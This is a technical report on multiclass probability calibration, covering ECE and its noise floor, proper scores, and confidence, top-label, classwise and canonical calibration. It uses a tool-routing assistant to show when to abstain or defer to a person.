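# Multiclass calibration: judging a model's probabilities over many options, and when to abstain or defer

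## Probabilities over many options, and what binary calibration checks

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, if it is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists developed this idea for yes/no events. Multiclass calibration extends it to forecasters, now mostly machine-learning models, that assign probabilities to three or more options. Calibration can then be defined in several ways, and a model can pass one check and fail another.

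Suppose a customer-service assistant has four tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund, change a delivery address or open a complaint. For one message, its model gives probabilities of 0.62 for the lookup, 0.25 for the refund, 0.08 for the address change and 0.05 for the complaint. The software around the model then has to run the lookup, ask the customer a question, or pass the message to a person. A wrong refund loses money, whereas a needless lookup only uses a moment of computing.

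Companies already sell models for this job. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a case in which Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, estimates whether a customer wants a refund, while ordinary application code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) quotes what two vendors promise about such numbers. TypeSafe says "Higher probability should correspond to a greater chance that the answer is correct", while Liquid AI promises "calibrated probabilities across a fixed set of outcomes". TypeSafe's promise concerns only the order of the numbers, so it would still hold if answers at 0.9 were right 60% of the time and answers at 0.6 were right 50% of the time. Software can treat 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right only under Liquid AI's promise.

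### From scores to a probability vector

The list (0.62, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05) is a probability vector: one number per option, none negative, summing to one. A neural network usually gets there in two steps. It first computes an unrestricted score for each option, the logit. Here the four logits might be 2.0, 1.1, 0 and −0.5. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that option k with logit zₖ gets

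pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The four exponentials are 7.39, 3.00, 1.00 and 0.61. They add up to 12.0, so the lookup's probability is 7.39 / 12.0, or 0.62. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so only differences between logits matter. The lookup's logit is 0.9 higher than the refund's, which makes its probability e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as large. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) gives the same formula for models that take a new list of options with each call. These models score every option with the same function, so the number of options, K, can change from call to call.

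The set of all probability vectors over K options is called the simplex. For three options, it is a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one option, the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a point on an edge gives zero probability to the option at the opposite corner. An option's probability is the point's distance from the edge opposite that option's corner, divided by the triangle's height. For four options, the simplex is a tetrahedron. For two, it is a line segment, where one number fixes the position, which is why the yes/no case is so much easier than the rest.

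Requiring probabilities to sum to one assumes that exactly one option is right. If the message calls for both a lookup and a refund, they can't both have a probability of 0.9. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* describes a question whose answer needs two passages of text. The probability was concentrated on one passage, and the split stayed uneven after the researchers replaced the names, dates and places with invented ones.

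Software often uses only the vector's largest entry, the top probability, which is 0.62 here. People often call it the model's confidence.

### Calibration of a yes/no forecast

In 1920 the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts in ten-point bands, with the number of times rain had followed. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce it. On 31 occasions the forecast lay between 20 and 29%, and rain followed on 7 of them, or 23%. On 15 occasions it lay in the forties, and rain followed on 8, or 53%. Binary calibration is that comparison and nothing more. Write f(X) for the forecast made from the information X, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value s that the forecast takes,

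P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s

The US National Weather Service has routinely given the public rain probabilities since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from several American programmes that weather forecasters can make such forecasts reliably.

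No single outcome can show that a forecast of 0.7 was wrong. The forecast misses by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that only a forecast of 0 or 1 can match one outcome exactly. Over ten forecasts of 0.7, however, seven hits match the forecast rate exactly. So one wrong lookup at 0.62 is no evidence against the assistant's model, but if only 400 of a thousand lookups at 0.62 were right, that would be strong evidence against it.

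A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with the average forecast in each bin on the horizontal axis and the share of those cases in which the event occurred on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points form a flatter line, too low on the right and also too high on the left, because a forecast of 0.1 for rain is also a forecast of 0.9 for no rain. Silva Filho and colleagues show that plotting each point at the middle of its bin, instead of at the average forecast, can put a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points half a bin's width off the diagonal.

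### Expected calibration error and its noise floor

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

Suppose the assistant's model has put a probability on "this is a refund request" for 100 messages, and someone has since checked them all.

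| Messages in bin | Average forecast | Actual refund requests | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 6 (0.12) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 12 (0.40) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 15 (0.75) | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The ECE of 0.07 means very little by itself. Twenty perfectly calibrated forecasts of 0.9 produce 18 refund requests on average, but 16, 17 or 19 are also common. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so bins with too many requests don't cancel out bins with too few. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore has an expected ECE above zero in any finite sample, and this expected value is the noise floor.

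*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives a formula for it. Under perfect calibration the number of hits in a bin with n cases and forecast p follows a binomial distribution, and the expected absolute gap is roughly √(2/π) × √(p(1−p)/n). Weighting the bins and adding them up gives

floor ≈ (1/N) × √(2/π) × Σ √(n p (1−p))

where N is the total number of cases. For the table above this comes to 0.05, with a standard deviation between samples of about 0.02, so 0.07 is unremarkable. The top bin on its own is a little more worrying. A forecaster whose 0.9 was accurate would see 15 or fewer requests out of 20 in only about 4% of samples, and this is the bin in which software would pay out without asking. With three bins to choose from, though, one result at the 4% level is not much of an alarm. More messages would settle it: with 10,000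 spread the same way, the floor drops to 0.005.

Hallenbeck does rather well on the same calculation. If we take the midpoint of each band as the forecast, the 1920 table has an ECE of about 0.05, below the floor of about 0.09. Silva Filho and colleagues read the higher bands as forecasts that were some ten points too low, but with 123 forecasts, a gap of that size could easily be luck.

The floor also rises with the number of bins, roughly as the square root of the ratio of bins to cases. In the simulator paper, one set of 1,000 test cases gave an ECE of 0.025 with 5 bins and 0.059 with 50. The floor rose by about as much, from 0.019 to 0.056, so the higher ECE is not evidence of worse calibration. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) finds that the sample-size bias grows as calibration improves, which makes small-sample claims about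 how much a correction helped especially unreliable.

Binning can also understate the error. If a model's probabilities are too high for half the cases in a bin and too low for the other half, the errors can cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that for any choice of bins, there are situations where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the paper's recalibrated model had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, and finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that. But noise also makes the measured error rise with the number of bins, so an ECE is hard to interpret without the bin count, the sample size and the floor. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this upward bias by learning a correction to the probabilities on one part of the data and measuring how much it helps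 on another part. A poorly fitted correction can then only make the estimate too low.

### Proper scores, and what recalibration cannot repair

A low ECE is also easy to obtain. *JUCAL* (2026) describes one way, which is to replace every top probability with the model's overall accuracy. This reduces ECE to zero and leaves accuracy unchanged, but the probability no longer separates safe cases from doubtful ones. A system can't use it to decide when to abstain, because any threshold would accept either every case or none.

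Scoring each forecast against its own outcome closes this loophole. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about weather forecasters who stated whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Brier's score adds up, over all the options, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for the option that occurred and 0 for the others. The formula covered any number of options from the start. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better, though many authors now halve it. In Brier's sample of ten forecasts, rain fell on three occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

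Log loss, the other common choice, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the option that turned out right. If the lookup was right, the vector (0.62, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05) has a Brier score of 0.22 and a log loss of 0.48. If the customer wanted to complain, the scores are 1.36 and 3.00. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single prediction that gives the right option a probability of zero makes it infinite.

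Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If the options really occur with probabilities q and the forecaster reports s, the expected score is

Σ (sⱼ − qⱼ)² + (1 − Σ qⱼ²)

The second term does not depend on the reported probabilities s, and the first is zero only when s equals q. Log loss splits the same way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to s replacing the squared distance as the first term and the entropy of q as the second.

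The same algebra separates calibration error from refinement loss. Among all the cases that received a particular vector s, the proportions in which each option was right form a vector c. The calibration error is the distance from s to c, and the refinement loss is the uncertainty that remains even when the probabilities are calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues work through ten cases with three options. Four cases received (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the first option was right in three of them and the second in one. The other six received (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the three options were right once, three times and twice, respectively. The average Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement loss. The average log loss is 1.12, of which 0.29 is calibration error and 0.83 is refinement loss.

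A recalibration step that replaced each vector with its observed proportions would remove the 0.19. It would also change a decision, since (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) would become (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), making the second option the most probable. It could not reduce the refinement loss of 0.52, because the model gave the same vector to six cases that had three different answers among them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits this loss into a part due to information in the input that the model's output lost and a part due to uncertainty that the input leaves open. In the ten-case example the best possible model would still score 0.45, so only 0.07 of the refinement loss was avoidable. With real data nobody knows the best possible model, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) notes that even the total refinement loss is hard to estimate. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification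 Metrics*, nevertheless prefers a calibration measure built on proper scores to ECE, partly because it applies directly to the whole vector.

### What "was the top answer right?" leaves out

The easiest way to apply yes/no calibration to the four-tool assistant is to treat its top probability as the forecast that its top answer is right. All the methods above then apply, and most published ECE figures for multiclass models come from this shortcut. It discards a lot of information, including the separate probabilities for the other three tools.

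A binary calibration check on the top probability pools the options, so it can hide errors on one of them. Suppose an assistant gives its top choice a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 messages. It chooses a lookup for 80 of them and is right on 72. It chooses a refund for the other 20 and is right on 8. Overall it is right on 80 of the 100 messages, which matches the 0.8 exactly, even though it is wrong on 12 of the 20 refunds.

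A check on the top answer also ignores the rest of the vector. The vectors (0.62, 0.36, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.62, 0.13, 0.13, 0.12) have the same top probability, but in the first case one question to the customer would probably decide between the top two options, while in the second there is no clear runner-up. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. The 10% should determine the next test, but a check on the top answer doesn't show whether that 10% is accurate.

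With K options, the top probability cannot fall below 1/K, so 0.5 shows no preference between two options but a strong preference among fifty. Some vendors rescale for this, and Brom and Weigang found three different formulas called "confidence". Laya, an open-weight model that returns option probabilities directly, reports the top probability and one minus the vector's entropy divided by log K. Jev reports (K × top probability − 1) / (K − 1). For the assistant's vector, the three formulas give 0.62, 0.28 and 0.49. A cut-off of 0.9 on Jev's number means a top probability of 0.95 with two options and 0.91 with ten. With K fixed, Jev's formula keeps cases in the same order as the top probability, but the entropy formula can reorder them when there are three or more options.

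How much calibration errors matter depends on what the software does with the probability. This report tests each definition of calibration against abstention, where a system declines to act because a score is below a threshold, and deferral, where it hands the case to a person or a stronger model. Both uses are much older than the current products, as *Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out in an audit of models like Jev. Brom and Weigang work out the simplest rule. If a wrong action costs 20 times as much as a human review, and the top probability is calibrated, the system should act alone only when that probability is above 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Suppose that answers at a stated 0.96 are right only 85% of the time. Acting on one then has an expected cost of three reviews, while sending it to a person would cost one. The same overconfidence at 0.6 would cause no extra loss under this rule,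 because those cases go to a person anyway.

Accuracy is a poor guide to which models have this problem. *TypedBench* (2026) had models assign priorities to support tickets. When under-prioritising a ticket cost more than over-prioritising it, acting on the probabilities was more expensive than taking the top answer for the two most accurate models, but less expensive for the weaker ones.

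## Confidence, top-label and classwise calibration

A model that assigns probabilities to many options can pass one calibration check and fail another, depending on which cases each check groups together. The assistant whose 0.8 confidence was accurate overall, but not for refunds, passes a check that pools all its answers and fails a check on refunds alone. Three groupings are common.

Write pₖ(X) for the probability that the model gives option k on input X, C for the option with the largest probability, M for that largest probability, and Y for the right option. Confidence calibration requires that, for every value m,

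P(Y = C | M = m) = m

Top-label calibration requires that, for every option k and every m,

P(Y = k | C = k, M = m) = m

Classwise calibration requires that, for every option k and every probability s,

P(Y = k | pₖ(X) = s) = s

Confidence calibration requires that 80% of the answers the model gives with probability 0.8 be right, whichever options it chose. Top-label calibration requires this separately for each chosen option, so 80% of the refunds chosen at 0.8 must be right, and so must 80% of the lookups chosen at 0.8. Classwise calibration groups cases by the probability the model gave one option, whether or not it chose that option. If the model gave a refund a probability of 0.25 on each of 200 messages, a refund must be the right answer for 50 of them, even if the model chose a lookup every time.

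### Origins and names

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed the classwise requirement in 2002, when they split multiclass problems into one yes/no problem per option. The pooled check on the top probability is older. Silva Filho and colleagues trace it to 1977 work by Lichtenstein and colleagues, but it became popular only after Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger used it on neural networks in 2017. In 2019, Kull, Perello-Nieto and colleagues named it "confidence calibration" in *Beyond temperature scaling*.

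In the same year, Kumar and colleagues defined an error measure for the same pooled check and called it "top-label calibration error". (They called classwise error "marginal".) Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, then introduced a stricter requirement that separates the answers by option and called it top-label calibration, so the term now has two meanings. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, use the older one, as does *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). A paper's formula usually shows which meaning it uses, because only Gupta and Ramdas's version has the chosen option to the right of the conditioning bar.

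### Two counterexamples

Suppose a model predicts A with confidence 0.8 on half of its cases and is right every time. On the other half it predicts B with confidence 0.8 and is right 60% of the time. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its confidence ECE is zero. But it is underconfident by 20 points when it predicts A and overconfident by 20 points when it predicts B, so its top-label error is 0.2. Gupta and Ramdas prove that confidence error never exceeds top-label error, so a model that is calibrated for each predicted option is also calibrated over all its answers.

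This example works even if A and B are the only options. Silva Filho and colleagues write that confidence and classwise calibration are equivalent in the binary case, but the model here has confidence calibration without classwise calibration. With two options, top-label calibration is the one that amounts to ordinary yes/no calibration, apart from ties.

Classwise calibration has a different gap. Suppose a model gives three vectors equally often:

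| Stated probabilities | True frequencies | Top probability | Chosen option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.35, 0.35) | 0.4 | 30% |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 | 60% |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 50% |

In each case, a random shuffle assigns the options to positions, and the true frequencies move with the stated probabilities. Each option therefore receives all nine entries equally often, so one calculation covers all three options. Two entries are 0.4, with true frequencies of 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.4. Three are 0.3, with frequencies of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.2, which average 0.3. Two are 0.1, with frequencies of 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The single entries of 0.5 and 0.6 are accurate, so every classwise check passes.

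Yet when the model's top probability is 0.4, the model is right only 30% of the time. The classwise check misses this because it mixes cases where an option at 0.4 is the model's choice with cases where it is the runner-up to an option at 0.5. In the first row, the model picks the option least likely to be correct.

Silva Filho and colleagues give a similar example with 40 cases, in which answers at 0.4 are right 7 times out of 20, and they call such models rare. They may be rare because a probability above 0.5 is always the largest in its vector. The cases in which refunds get 0.8, for example, are exactly the cases in which the model chooses a refund at 0.8. Classwise and top-label calibration are therefore the same requirement above 0.5, and they can differ only when the top probability is 0.5 or less. Gruber and Buettner's theorem ranking the calibration errors states that zero classwise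 error implies zero error on the top probability. The example above contradicts this, but the implication does hold for a model whose top probability always exceeds 0.5.

### The reduction to binary problems

All three requirements are statements about yes/no forecasts, and Gupta and Ramdas build a general method on this. The test for confidence calibration uses one data set, in which each case contributes its top probability as the forecast and "the answer was right" as the event. The test for top-label calibration splits those records into K data sets by chosen option. The test for classwise calibration uses K data sets that each contain every case, with pₖ as the forecast and "option k was right" as the event. Any binary tool, such as a reliability diagram, an ECE or a correction method, can then run on each data set separately.

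The recipe extends to the second and third most probable options, with or without separating the cases by option. It doesn't extend to canonical calibration, which conditions on the whole probability vector. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko and Benmerzoug, 2022) later proved that, for several notions of calibration, solving a simpler, reduced problem also minimises the corresponding error in the full problem.

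With 1,000 labelled messages and four tools, a classwise check has 1,000 records for each tool, while a top-label check splits the 1,000 among the tools. If the assistant rarely opens a complaint, the complaint data set may hold only a few dozen records.

Gupta and Ramdas think the split is justified despite that drawback. In their example, a doctor's model gives disease D as a patient's most likely diagnosis, with probability 0.6, and the patient is told that this probability is confidence calibrated. This means that 60% of all people given any diagnosis at 0.6 have the diagnosed disease. But the patient wants to know what share of the people told "D, 0.6" have D. The model gives two diagnoses at 0.6, equally often, and is right 20% of the time on one and 100% on the other, so 0.6 is correct only as an average over the two. Because a model always reports the chosen option along with its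 probability, Gupta and Ramdas see no justification for conditioning on the probability alone.

This argument seems right for anyone who acts on a single diagnosis, but it also supports a stronger condition than top-label calibration. If the patient sees the model's whole probability vector, including the numbers for the second and third most likely diseases, the same reasoning requires conditioning on those numbers too, which is canonical calibration. Gupta and Ramdas reply that with even four or five options, nobody can achieve or verify that in practice. Top-label calibration is therefore a compromise between what the user has been told and what the data can support. By contrast, an operator who only wants to know the total number of errors, and considers all errors equally bad, loses little by pooling.

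### What the experiments found

The paper's main example uses ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among test images with a top probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the average top probability was 0.545 and overall accuracy was nearly the same. But accuracy was about 20% when the model chose class 1 and about 90% when it chose class 8.

Those two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Almost 92% of the 10,000 test images had a top probability above 0.9, so the band around 0.55 probably holds about a hundred images, or ten per class. With ten classes, samples that small will produce some extreme rates by chance. A smaller discrepancy in the top band is better evidence. The pooled error there was about 0.01, but the error for class 4 was about 0.05 on the roughly 800 images where the model chose that class. Sampling noise with 800 images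 is around 0.01 at most.

Across four network architectures, the measured top-label error on CIFAR-10 was often two to three times the confidence error. Part of that difference is noise, since splitting a bin by option can only raise the measured error, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, report a larger difference on ImageNet. After histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, the pooled error fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the same error computed class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. ImageNet has a thousand classes and about 50 validation images for each, so much of the 0.181 must be noise. Still, the correction looks much more effective when the error is pooled than when it is computed class by class.

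Gupta and Ramdas also tested whether a correction designed for a particular notion of calibration improves that kind of calibration. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning run separately for each chosen class lowered ResNet-50's average top-label error from 0.025 to 0.020 and its worst error in any combination of class and bin from 0.315 to 0.107. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same method raised the average error from 0.118 to 0.143, probably because there was too little data. The model chose one of the classes for only 31 of the 5,000 calibration images. The classwise version could use all 5,000 images for every class, and lowered classwise error from 0.0022 to 0.0016. Gupta and Ramdas expect histogram binning to be competitive with at least 200 cases per class.

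They also prove, without assuming anything about the data, that with k calibration cases in every bin, the expected top-label error after histogram binning is at most about √(1/(2k)). This bound is 0.1 with 50 cases per bin, and guaranteeing 0.02 would take 1,250 cases in every bin of every option. Actual errors are usually much smaller.

### Why average classwise error shrinks

Two of the figures above look odd side by side. ResNet-50's top-label error was 0.025 with ten classes and 0.118 with a hundred, but its classwise error fell from 0.0046 to 0.0022. The classifier did not become better calibrated for individual classes. The usual definition of classwise ECE adds up the error for each option and divides by K:

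classwise ECE = (1/K) × Σₖ (average gap between pₖ and the frequency of k)

For any option, the gap in a bin is at most the stated probability plus the observed frequency, since neither is negative. Averaged over all the bins, the error for option k is therefore at most

(average probability given to k) + (share of cases in which k is right)

Over all K options, the first terms add up to 1 because the probabilities sum to one on every case, and the second terms add up to 1 because exactly one option is right on every case. The K errors therefore sum to at most 2, and their average is at most 2/K. A model that is always certain of one option when another is always right reaches this ceiling.

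| Data set | Options | Top-label error | Average classwise error | Ceiling, 2/K | Sum of classwise errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.0046 | 0.2 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.118 | 0.0022 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The sum grows almost fivefold, as the top-label error does, although some of both increases is noise from the sparser data. For an agent with 150 tools, the highest possible classwise ECE is 0.013, so a vendor could report a classwise ECE of 0.01 for a model that is three quarters of the way to the worst possible score. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) also points out that the factor 1/K lowers the error as options are added.

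The ceiling is useful for checking published figures. Kull and colleagues define classwise ECE as an average over the K classes, which can't exceed 0.02 on CIFAR-100. They report values as high as 0.47 on that dataset, so those values must be sums over the classes.

### Weights, thresholds and sums

Kumar and colleagues let the user weight the options. They multiply each option's squared gap by a weight for how much its calibration matters, 1/K by default, and take the square root of the sum. Someone worried about refunds can put most of the weight on that option. The weights reflect one user's priorities, so errors computed with different weights can't be compared. Weights also don't help much with rare options. If refund is the correct option for 1% of messages and its average predicted probability is 1%, its average absolute gap can't exceed 0.02, however bad the predictions are on the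 few refund messages.

Most entries in a long probability vector are close to zero and nearly accurate, and Nixon and colleagues note that including them can shrink the score. They suggest counting only probabilities above a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020) sets the threshold at 1/K. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, this gave a classwise error of 0.049, on a similar scale to the 0.036 for the top probability. One correction method, fitted on 1,000 cases, roughly halved the error on the top probability, to 0.019, but left the classwise error at 0.049.

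But a threshold discards the cases in which the model wrongly gave an option a very low probability. If the model gives refunds a probability of 0.0005 on messages where that option is right 2% of the time, the check leaves those predictions out. Nixon and colleagues add that thresholds give more weight to the classes in which the model is most confident.

Adding the errors without dividing by K gives a scale from 0 to 2 for any number of options. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, define the measure this way, and *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) sums squared errors. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) divides by K, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses. The name "static calibration error" doesn't show which one is meant, because Nixon and colleagues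 introduced it for the average, while Manokhin and Grønhaug use it for the sum. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), the widely used code for it pools the classes, which gives a different quantity from either.

Summing the calibration errors of all the options counts overconfidence twice. If every answer has a top probability of 0.9 and 80% are right, the chosen options got 0.1 too much on average and the others together got 0.1 too little, so the sum is at least 0.2. The sum also adds up the noise from every option.

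### Bins for classwise error

The amount of noise depends on the bins. Suppose the agent with 150 tools has 3,000 labelled messages, so that each tool is the correct choice for about 20. With 15 bins of equal width, nearly all of a tool's 3,000 probabilities fall in the lowest bin, below 0.067, and the other 14 bins might hold only 20 between them. If those 20 are spread evenly, the noise-floor formula gives a perfectly calibrated model an expected error of about 0.0026 when averaged over the tools, a fifth of the largest possible average. Summed over the 150 tools, the expected error is about 0.39.

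Giving each bin the same number of cases avoids nearly empty bins. Nixon and colleagues recommend this because rankings of correction methods then change less with the number of bins. With 150 tools, though, each of the fifteen bins holds 200 probabilities. Fourteen would contain only tiny probabilities, and the last would mix the 20 predictions that matter with 180 that don't. In that bin, overconfidence at 0.9 could cancel out underconfidence at 0.02. Dropping the tiny probabilities before forming the bins helps, but has the drawback already described.

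Gupta and Ramdas fix the number of cases per bin at between 50 and 150 and let the number of bins vary. They tried this for top-label calibration on a data set of forest types, where the most common type is about 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The rarest had 183 calibration cases and got a single bin. When they gave every type 50 bins instead, the errors on the rare types went up. A single bin shows little about how accuracy changes with the stated probability, but 183 cases are too few to estimate this well with more bins.

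### Thresholding the top probability

Suppose a system acts whenever its top probability is at least t. Under confidence calibration, the share of those actions that are right equals their average top probability, which is at least t. This holds for any t, but only for the mix of options used to check calibration.

The earlier model is always right about A and right 60% of the time about B, but gives both a probability of 0.8. If a wrong action costs as much as four human reviews, the break-even threshold is 0.75, so the system acts on every case. Its errors cost an average of 0.8 reviews per case, compared with 1 for reviewing everything. Acting on A and sending B to a person would cost only 0.5. If the share of B cases rises, for example because a faulty product brings in a wave of refund requests, accuracy falls towards 60% while the stated probability stays at 0.8.

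Top-label calibration gives the same guarantee separately for each option the model chooses. An operator can then require a confidence of 0.95 for refunds and 0.6 for lookups, and a change in how often the model chooses each option doesn't by itself break the guarantee. Top-label calibration still doesn't show which option is right when the chosen one is wrong.

Exact classwise calibration is as good as top-label calibration for any threshold above 0.5. At lower thresholds it guarantees nothing about the chosen option, even though with fifty tools a top probability of 0.4 can be a strong preference worth acting on. A low classwise ECE assures much less than exact calibration does. With 150 tools, a model that is right 80% of the time at a stated 0.9 can still have a classwise ECE of only 0.0013.

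A model that always returns the options' overall frequencies satisfies confidence, top-label and classwise calibration, so none of the three guarantees that any case will clear the threshold. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison of 21 classifiers on yes/no tasks, a model of this kind had the best average rank on a binned calibration index. The most useful figures for choosing a threshold are the accuracy above it for each option the model chooses and the number of cases used to calculate each accuracy.

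## Canonical calibration: checking the whole vector

Canonical calibration groups cases by the complete probability vector. Take all the messages for which the four-tool assistant gave exactly 0.62 to a lookup, 0.25 to a refund, 0.08 to an address change and 0.05 to a complaint. Under canonical calibration, a lookup is right for 62% of them, a refund for 25%, an address change for 8% and a complaint for 5%. If p(X) is the vector that the model gives on input X, the requirement for every vector v and every option k is

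P(Y = k | p(X) = v) = vₖ

Lane lists "joint", "full" and "strong" calibration as other names for it.

Canonical calibration implies confidence, top-label and classwise calibration, by averaging. Cases with a top probability of 0.8 can be grouped by their full probability vector. In every group the chosen option is right 80% of the time, so it is right 80% of the time overall. The same argument works for cases where the model chose a refund with probability 0.8, and for cases where it gave a refund a probability of 0.25 but didn't choose it.

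Canonical calibration also makes sums of probabilities accurate, which classwise calibration does not. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, describe an image classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, while their sum is a poor forecast of "cat or dog". The same can happen to the assistant. Suppose it gives four vectors equally often, with the options in the order lookup, address change, refund, complaint:

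| Stated probabilities | True frequencies | Lookup or address change, stated | Lookup or address change, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.5, 0, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model gives each option a probability of 0.4 in two rows and 0.1 in the other two. The option's true frequency averages 0.4 over the first pair and 0.1 over the second, so every classwise check passes. But suppose the company automates lookups and address changes and sends everything else to a person. When the model gives an 80% chance that a message is one of those two routine types, the true chance is only 60%.

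Even a canonically calibrated model can be inaccurate. A model that always returns the options' overall frequencies passes this check and the three weaker ones, because all its cases form a single group. Gopalan and colleagues require that correction methods not increase the model's squared loss, to stop them from reaching zero calibration error this way.

### Why testing takes so many cases

The obvious test is to divide the simplex into cells and compare the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies in each. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, each vector divides ten tenths among K options, so there are C(K + 9, 10) possible vectors, where C is the binomial coefficient.

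| Options | Vectors on a grid of tenths |
|---|---|
| 3 | 66 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 150 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

A check on the top probability needs about ten bins for any K. With 1,000 labelled messages and four tools, the full grid averages three or four messages per cell, and with 150 tools nearly every cell is empty. Real models' vectors fill only part of the grid, since most lie near a corner or an edge. But the uncertain cases, where the choice between acting and abstaining is hardest, are spread most thinly across the cells.

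Gopalan and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this problem in general. Their result uses a measure called distance to calibration, which *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) studies for yes/no forecasts. This measure is more stable than ECE. For example, if an event happens half the time, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated. If the forecaster instead says 0.51 whenever the event is about to happen and 0.49 whenever it isn't, the exact calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.49, because the event follows every forecast of 0.51 and no forecast of 0.49. But each forecast is only 0.01 from the calibrated forecast of 0.5, so the distance to calibration is at most 0.01.

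For K options, imagine replacing each stated vector v by another vector u, chosen so that the replacements are canonically calibrated. The distance to calibration is the smallest average change that achieves this:

distance = min E[ Σₖ |uₖ − vₖ| ]

Suppose a test has to accept every canonically calibrated model and reject every model at distance α or more, and be right at least two thirds of the time in both situations. Once K is large enough, the test needs at least

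(c/α)^((K−1)/2)

labelled cases, where c is a fixed constant. When α is smaller than c, every two additional options multiply the requirement by c/α. The theorem gives no value for c, so it doesn't say how many cases four or ten options need.

The proof compares two models that give the same vectors, all at least ε apart and not too close to a corner of the simplex. About (c/ε)^(K−1) such vectors fit into the simplex, and both models use them equally often. For the calibrated model, the right option is drawn afresh in every case, with the probabilities in the vector. For the fixed-answer model, one right option is drawn for each vector in advance and never changes. If the second option is drawn for the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it is right every time that vector appears. This model is badly miscalibrated, and calibrating it would require moving its vectors by at least a fixed fraction of ε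 on average.

Until a vector repeats, the two models produce data with identical statistics, so no test can tell them apart. By the birthday paradox, the number of cases before the first repeat is roughly the square root of the number of vectors, which is why the exponent is (K − 1)/2 rather than K − 1. If the set had as many vectors as the grid of tenths for 150 options, the first repeat would take about 58 million cases on average.

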